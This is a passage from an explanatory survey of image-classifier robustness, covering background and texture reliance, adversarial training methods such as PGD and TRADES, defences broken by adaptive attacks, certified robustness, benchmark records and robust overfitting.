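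ImageNet-9 measures that for ImageNet. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. They then pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. In a third version, they removed the object and covered the gap with strips of background. The results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, were:

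| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only (chance is 11%) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks are equally accurate on unaltered images, but random backgrounds lower the accuracy of one by 6.0 percentage points and the other by 14.3. Across all the networks tested, the drop was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Neither finer classes nor more training images explained the difference, and adversarial training did not reduce the drop. Training on randomly assigned backgrounds almost eliminated it, which is good evidence that the link between background and label in the training data causes the dependence on backgrounds.

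Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40% to 50% accuracy on ordinary test images. The 17.8% score in the table is harder to interpret because the covered area can reveal the missing object's size. A network trained on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, even though it had never seen a natural background.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they could make the network answer with the background's class by changing only the background. A single insect background caused the network to classify about half of the non-insect objects as insects. For about 35% of the test images, the network was right on the original image but wrong when the object was placed on a random background. More accurate networks were generally better at classifying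 backgrounds alone, but lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

*ObjectNet* varies backgrounds without cutting and pasting. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions for the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40% to 45% lower than they did on ImageNet. Because all three conditions vary at once, this drop measures their combined effect, though people sometimes cite it as a result about backgrounds. The collection is also biased, because it contains only indoor objects that people commonly own and can move (*ObjectNet Dataset*, 2020).

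More recent networks still depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings by how far apart ten trained classifiers place the object's class and the background's original class. Accuracy fell as this distance grew in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The curve looked different when distances came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so the steady decline holds for visual similarity but not for every kind of relatedness. For one vision transformer, they also examined which class each image patch pointed to. In some errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong, but most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds occurred where few patches pointed to the object.

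### Small objects and objects in the corner

Photographers usually put the subject in the middle and make it large. According to Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, objects in ImageNet's validation images are mostly near the centre and fill about half of the picture on average. To see what happens otherwise, they cut out the rectangle around each object, resized it, and pasted it into the centre or the top right corner of a picture measuring 224 by 224 pixels. The background was either the object's own, with the original object painted out, or a random one. ResNet-50 had these accuracies:

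| Object size in pixels | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 72.4% | 55.9% | 70.2% | 55.6% |
| 84 × 84 | 62.2% | 23.4% | 56.8% | 24.2% |
| 56 × 56 | 45.8% | 11.8% | 36.7% | 6.8% |

For centred objects, a random background lowered accuracy by 17 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 34 points when it filled a sixteenth. Shrinking an object removes detail, which lowers accuracy even on the object's own background, and exposes more of the scene. In a harder version of the test, Fatima and colleagues placed objects, mostly dogs, on backgrounds from classes that a network can often recognise from the background alone, such as "snorkel" and "bobsled". With small objects in the corner, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, fell from 38.6% on the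 objects' own backgrounds to 1.0% on these.

Fatima and colleagues conclude that networks also use the background more when the object is far from the centre, but the evidence for this is weaker. Moving an object to the corner usually lowered accuracy on both kinds of background. For ResNet-50, the accuracy gap between the two backgrounds was slightly smaller in the corner at every object size. For the other four networks, the gap was 1 to 5 points larger in the corner with the largest objects, but smaller with the smallest. They tested only one corner, and their rectangles include a little of the original background around each object.

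### The cue-conflict test

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of spurious correlations, lists texture with backgrounds and secondary objects as a non-essential feature. Texture is a less clear case, though, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Its texture would be a core feature by Singla and Feizi's definition, even if people usually recognize an elephant by its outline.

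Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set the two cues against each other (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures they produced 1,280 such images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

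shape score = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

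Classifiers may rely on texture because it is enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small patches but cannot use how the patches fit together. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet class among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They also trained and tested both networks on a version of ImageNet they had repainted in the styles of random paintings. The BagNet's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Training on the repainted images also raised ResNet-50's shape score from 22% to 81%.

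Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also trace the preference for texture mainly to the training data. They trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

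Random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training, makes texture more useful to classifiers. To add variety, the training program usually crops a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop may show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape score of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops but kept at least 64% of each picture. They also added colour distortion, blur and noise, applied the changes more often and trained for longer, and the shape score reached 62.2%.

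With the same changes, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. This drop is expected if texture helps on ImageNet's own test images, but milder crops can also reduce accuracy by giving the network less varied images.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion. In the cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more area than the shape. It also includes colours and fragments of outline. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

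Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they found that agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's 21%. The shape score doesn't show how low these rates are, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

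Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

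| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Losing local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, so the researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training, with more varied changes to the training images and a longer schedule, greatly reduced the losses in accuracy without changing the network's design. However, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, while people lost about 2%. The network therefore depends on texture much more than people do, though it depends on local shape even more.

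A forced choice and a suppression test can disagree because the first measures which cue outweighs the other, while the second measures whether the classifier still works without one of them. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for each class, with texture worth 3 points and shape worth 2, and chooses the class with the highest total. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the classifier always answers "elephant". On an ordinary cat with the texture removed, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets none, so the answer stays correct. This classifier therefore gets a shape score of zero on the forced choice, even though it shows no reliance on texture in the suppression test.

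Suppressing cues has problems too, several of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. No filter removes one cue completely and leaves the others intact. Shuffling tiles creates artificial edges, and some networks may have seen similar alterations during training. The tests with people used brief exposures and only 16 categories. Most of the photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder images.

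There is also no obvious way to tell whether shuffling tiles and smoothing surfaces do equal damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put such changes on a common scale. From a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements, they computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined the damage as

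damage = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(clean images)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The study then compared blur, which reduces texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which supports the original claim about texture.

This does not settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues replaced both of the main alterations that Burgert and colleagues had used, so the matching may not be the only reason for the different result. Their blur also harmed shape, reducing one of two shape measures to 57% of its value on clean images. And handcrafted measurements may not capture all the information that a neural network uses. The results agree more on the scale of the cues than on their type. A basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3 by 3 shuffle, and BagNets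 classify fairly well from tiny patches, so much of what these networks use is local, whether it is called texture or local shape.

The balance also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three domains. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape did the most damage. On medical images, removing colour substantially lowered accuracy in most datasets. The exception was chest X-rays, which are already grey. The networks relied on texture more for satellite and aerial images than in the other two domains. Repeating patterns largely define classes such as fields and residential areas, so texture may be the core feature there.

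## How does adversarial training work, and which errors does it remove?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on image x with a permitted change δ while the parameters θ stay fixed. E averages this loss over images and their labels, and the outer minimum means that training looks for parameters that make the average small. If the average came close to zero, almost no permitted change could make the network misclassify an image, whatever method an attacker used to find it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program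 approximates it with PGD.

### One training step

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack every image with PGD, using the network as it currently is. The attack starts from a random point within 8 brightness steps of the image and takes seven steps of size 2.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
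4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, and the attack cuts this to 20%. The loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61. In ordinary training, the network would learn little more from this picture, because each image changes the parameters in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct class. This factor is only 0.1 for the original picture, but 0.8 for the attacked version. The next time the picture comes up, the program computes a new attack against the changed network, so memorising the old perturbation does not help.

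Changing the parameters in step 4 also changes which perturbation is the worst, so this step might not lower the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions. Adversarial training does not meet the theorem's conditions, because neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

To check the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find perturbations with much higher loss. This has held up fairly well, since AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy of their public CIFAR-10 network under attack by only three points.

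The attack in step 2 must be strong enough. Networks trained on FGSM images at the full CIFAR-10 budget adapted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. The network also needs enough capacity. Some small networks that learned the task well from unaltered images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD instead.

Adversarial training is slow. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient, which is about as much computation as a whole step of ordinary training. A ten-step attack plus the update takes eleven such rounds, so a one-day training run becomes an eleven-day run. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual slowdown at more than tenfold, though it also cites algorithms that avoid most of it. A shorter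 attack also saves time. The four ImageNet networks studied in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) were trained against three-step PGD.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained was much more accurate against attacks computed on other networks than against attacks computed on itself. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% against attacks computed on an ordinarily trained copy, so adversarial training had removed nearly all the errors that such attacks cause. Its accuracy was 64.2% against attacks computed on a second adversarially trained copy.

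### TRADES

An attacked image can go wrong in two ways. Either the network already mislabels the original, or it labels the original correctly but a permitted change can carry the image across the boundary into another class. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the error into two parts:

robust error = error on clean images + boundary error

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one image is essentially

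L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. For the second, the attacker looks for the permitted version x′ whose class probabilities p(x′) differ most from the original's, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The weight β sets how much a change in these probabilities counts compared with a wrong answer on the original image.

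For example, in a task with two classes, a network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The first term is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.31. The total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6. In the latter case, the second term contributes about 95% of the total.

The second term does not contain the label, so it does not penalise a network for giving the same wrong answer before and after the attack. Trainers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The term is at its minimum, zero, when the attacked image is identical to the original. The gradient there is also zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy.

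Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. A larger network trained with β = 6 reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the public network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

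The best weight depends on the network and the data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with TRADES on a much larger set of images. Raising the weight β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%, peaking at β = 3.

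### Defences that only looked robust

Many other defences were reported to have high robust accuracy but later failed against attacks designed for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place.

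Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of up to 8 brightness steps can push many values over a rounding threshold, so harmful changes may well exist within the budget. To find them, Athalye and colleagues round the image as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there. This gradient is inexact, but because the rounded image is close to the original, it is good enough to follow over many steps.

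Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it, which makes any single gradient unreliable, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Others first put the image through a computation with many repeated steps, which makes the gradient extremely small or large. The attacker can avoid needing this gradient by searching only among images that the computation leaves unchanged.

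Under such attacks, four of the seven defences had an accuracy of 0%. The other three had accuracies of 5%, 9% and 55%, the last on handwritten digits. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of the seven papers also proposed adding. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 47%.

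Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack on a defence has probably got stuck. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or an attacker who cannot see the parameters may beat one who can. The defended model's accuracy may also stay above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit.

Some defences failed even without a specially designed attack. Zhang and colleagues tested two older methods that never train on attacked images, one that uses random noise and one that penalises the network's gradients. Both had above 94% accuracy on clean images, but plain 20-step PGD cut their accuracy to 0.15% and 0%.

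Researchers who proposed defences then began to design attacks against their own work, but these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had attempted such tests. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can automate this kind of attack.

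AutoAttack, which appeared a month later, is automated, but Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench makes the automated test more trustworthy by limiting which classifiers it accepts. According to Croce and colleagues, it excludes those that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to attack the entries. An excluded defence might still be good, but there is no standard way to check.

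### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified methods avoid the contest between attacks and defences by proving, for a given image, that no permitted change can alter the label. One of them, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small shift of the image changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p*, the answer is safe against every change with an ℓ2 length below

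σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.98, this is about 0.51, just over RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The share of test images that are correct and have such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, where an attack gives an upper bound. RobustBench leaves lower bounds out because, as Croce and colleagues explain, they often fall far below the true figure, especially for networks whose training did not aim at a proof. Training for a proof has had a high price. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. In the 2019 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a provable defence from the year before had a clean accuracy of 27.07% and kept 23.54% under PGD.

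### Current records

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets less than 1% of images right under attack at 8/255. The highest scores on RobustBench that *VanillaBench* recorded in July 2026 were:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

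CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network in the first row gets about 640 wrong without any attack. AutoAttack causes errors on about 1,830 more, and the network still classifies the remaining 7,528 correctly. The ImageNet score is not directly comparable because the budget is half as large and there are 1,000 classes.

All four networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. That network has the same basic architecture, WideResNet-94-16, as the one in the first row.

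The best CIFAR-10 score on the leaderboard in 2021 was 66.56%. Progress on ImageNet has been faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed the record with 38.61%, and the best score rose by more than 23 points over about the next two years. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, so it may lag behind published work.

### Synthetic images and larger networks

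Much of the recent gain on CIFAR-10 came from generated training images. Wu and colleagues used 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. That is a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. They varied the share of generated images in the training of a mid-sized vision transformer:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
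|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Robust and clean accuracy both rose by 17 points. The real images were hardly necessary once the network had enough generated ones. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets, so a convolutional network would probably gain less. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so these scores are probably a few points too high.

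Larger networks also helped, but mostly when they trained for longer. After 2,000 passes through the training data, the mid-sized transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack and a larger one scored 72.17%. Tripling the mid-sized network's training raised its score to 72.52%. After 10,000 passes, the larger network reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. The network with the best robust accuracy on RobustBench scores slightly higher under attack but about two points lower on clean images.

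Results on ImageNet also suggest that longer training helps. The 2022 transformer study adversarially trained a model called ViT-B for ten passes through the data with its improved recipe, and the model scored 34.62% under AutoAttack. The ViT-B that Reznik and colleagues used was trained for 300 passes with stronger random alterations to the training images, and it scored 49.7%. Their two largest networks, each with nearly 200 million parameters, scored 60.1% and 62.3%. These last three scores come from a sample of 1,000 images. The recipes also differ in several ways, so comparing the scores does not isolate the effect of size or of training time. Even the best networks still fail on many attacked images.

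### What changes inside the network

The two-measurement model, based on work by Ilyas and colleagues, shows why adversarial training drops non-robust features. Ordinary training gives the faint measurement ten times the weight of the visible one, even though an attacker who can change both measurements by 0.2 reverses the faint one's link to the class.

The classifier does best under attack when it weights each measurement by the part of its average that remains after the attack, divided by its variance. If nothing remains, the best weight is zero. The classifier then uses only the visible measurement, which lowers its clean accuracy by 8 points but raises its accuracy under attack from 44% to 79%.

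An attack budget of 0.05 would halve the faint measurement's average, but training would still give it about five times the weight of the visible one. Whether training drops a feature therefore depends on the budget and on how strongly the feature separates the classes, not on whether the feature is part of the object. A classifier may well still use the water behind a duck to identify the duck.

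The same model may explain why adversarial training changes the gradients. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient points mostly along the faint measurement, while the robust classifier's points entirely along the visible one. Something similar happens with photographs. When Tsipras and colleagues (2019) displayed gradients with respect to the pixels as pictures, those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks tended to follow the edges and other visible parts of the object.

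Reznik and colleagues cite further studies in which researchers optimised images to control the outputs or internal activity of adversarially trained networks. These images also affected both people's responses and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. Reznik and colleagues point out that a partial overlap between the networks and biological vision would be enough to produce such effects.

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training also reduces superposition in their toy networks. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that this happens because the network drops features, so the directions of those that remain need to overlap less. He used the same kind of network, with half of the adversarial training loss coming from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction in the hidden layer had a length below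 0.01.

In his first experiment, all the features were alike. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary networks did at all four sparsity levels he reports. This is weak evidence, because he chose those levels from the range where the difference consistently appears.

His main experiment used synthetic data in which he decided beforehand which features were robust. He picked 30 features at random and multiplied their values by 6, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 so that a small perturbation could swamp them. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features he had shrunk. The ordinary network dropped none at the two levels where features were rarest, so the attacks explain why the adversarially trained network dropped features in those cases.

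The result is very clean, partly because the design makes the faint features easy to drop. The 70 faint features together carry only about 0.3% of the total squared signal, so a network that drops them reconstructs its input almost as well as before. The attack also has a length of roughly 1, several times the largest value a faint feature can take. In photographs, the division is less sharp and dropping features loses more useful information. The fixed-order experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features alone can support 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Elimadi's network also reconstructs its input rather than classifying it. He suggests using sparse autoencoders to test whether the same features disappear from real networks.

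## Why do attacks within the trained limit still succeed?

Even the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attacks no larger than those it trained against. Results on training images suggest that such networks do learn to resist these attacks, but that their robustness often fails to carry over to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that withstood attacks on nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the network was not too small, or the training attacks too weak, for it to learn resistance. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images, although it still labeled about 87% of the clean test images correctly.

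### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues showed how this can happen with two classes of normally distributed data. Each example is a list of *d* numbers. The numbers follow a fixed pattern in one class and the negative of that pattern in the other, with random noise added to each number. A simple learner flips the sign of the second class's examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

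Suppose *d* is 10,000, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If the learner has seen only one example, its weights are mostly noise. This hardly matters on clean data, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new example, and their combined effect on the score mostly cancels. For the first class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost never wrong. An attacker who can move every number by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, nearly all of it due to noise, so the average score drops to about −10,300. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

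In general, when the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of *d*, one example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than roughly ε²√*d* / log *d* examples, the error under attack stays close to 50%.

The number of extra examples that robust learning needs depends on the form of the data. In a second model of the data, every value is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Adding this rounding step greatly reduced how many examples networks needed on MNIST. It would not work on photographs, where intermediate shades matter.

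Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a far worse case. All but one of the numbers in each example are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. The last number is tiny, but its sign always matches the label, so an ordinary classifier can rely on it alone. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, and it cannot infer the labels of combinations missing from its training data. With 23 numbers there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, which leaves average robust accuracy below 51% for any learning method. Photographs cannot be this hard to learn from, since similar pictures usually have the same label, but the example shows that a perfect robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible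 to learn.

To test whether CIFAR-10 shares anything with this example, Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are fixed patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained two types of network on images rebuilt from only some of the components. One type was ordinary, and the other was designed so that its output can't change by more than its input does. This design makes it possible to prove that no change to an image up to an ℓ2 length of 36/255 will alter its label.

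| Components kept | Share of the variation | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Robust network, test images proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and all after 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

A network can reach 85% accuracy using only the faint components after the first 512, but an attacker can easily overwrite them. The 16 strongest components are hard to overwrite, but they mainly help a network memorise. An ordinary network using only these classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 43% of the test images. This supports the idea that non-robust features are a property of the dataset, and explains why a learner that has to ignore these features needs more examples.

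Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test images proved correct by about 5 points, with total computation held fixed. Extra computation on the same images helped much less. These networks did not undergo adversarial training, so the shortage of data affects more than one method. The shortage may also be very large. Prach and Lampert estimate that the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical new image to have a training image within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Networks do not have to rely on such close matches, but the estimate gives an idea of how thinly 50,000 images cover the space.

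### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, researchers often continue long after a network has memorised its training images, because test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training program first reduced the size of its parameter updates. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

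| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best version from any point in training. Penalizing large parameters and training on partly masked or blended images did not improve much on early stopping. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier did. Combined with early stopping, the extra images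 raised robust accuracy to 59.8%, as one would expect if the network had too little data.

Larger networks overfitted too, but they were more robust than smaller ones both at their best and at the end of training. Network size therefore does not seem to be the problem. Rice and colleagues did not find a full explanation.

Much of the advantage TRADES showed over plain adversarial training in earlier comparisons seems to have come from when its training stopped. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best point, using the network design they list for TRADES, the model reached 57.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than the 56.61% reported for TRADES.

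With very few images, adversarial training can be worse than ordinary training even on attacked images. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier in which one measurement predicts the label and many others are noise. Suppose the two classes are 12 apart on the useful measurement and an attacker can move each example 4.5 toward the other class, leaving them only 3 apart. If there are fewer examples than measurements, the classes also differ by chance in the noise, and the classifier trained on attacked examples relies more on those chance differences. It becomes less sensitive to the attack, but makes so many more mistakes on clean data that its total error under attack rises.

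Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs. They trained networks on small subsets of a version of Waterbirds, against an attacker who could brighten or darken the bird but not the background. Adversarial training raised the error under attack with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. Adversarial training against black masks of 2 by 2 pixels had a similar effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10. All these attacks visibly weaken the object. The experiments do not show that the same happens with small ℓ∞ changes, and such a severe shortage of training images cannot explain the errors of networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

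### How far more images and computing can go

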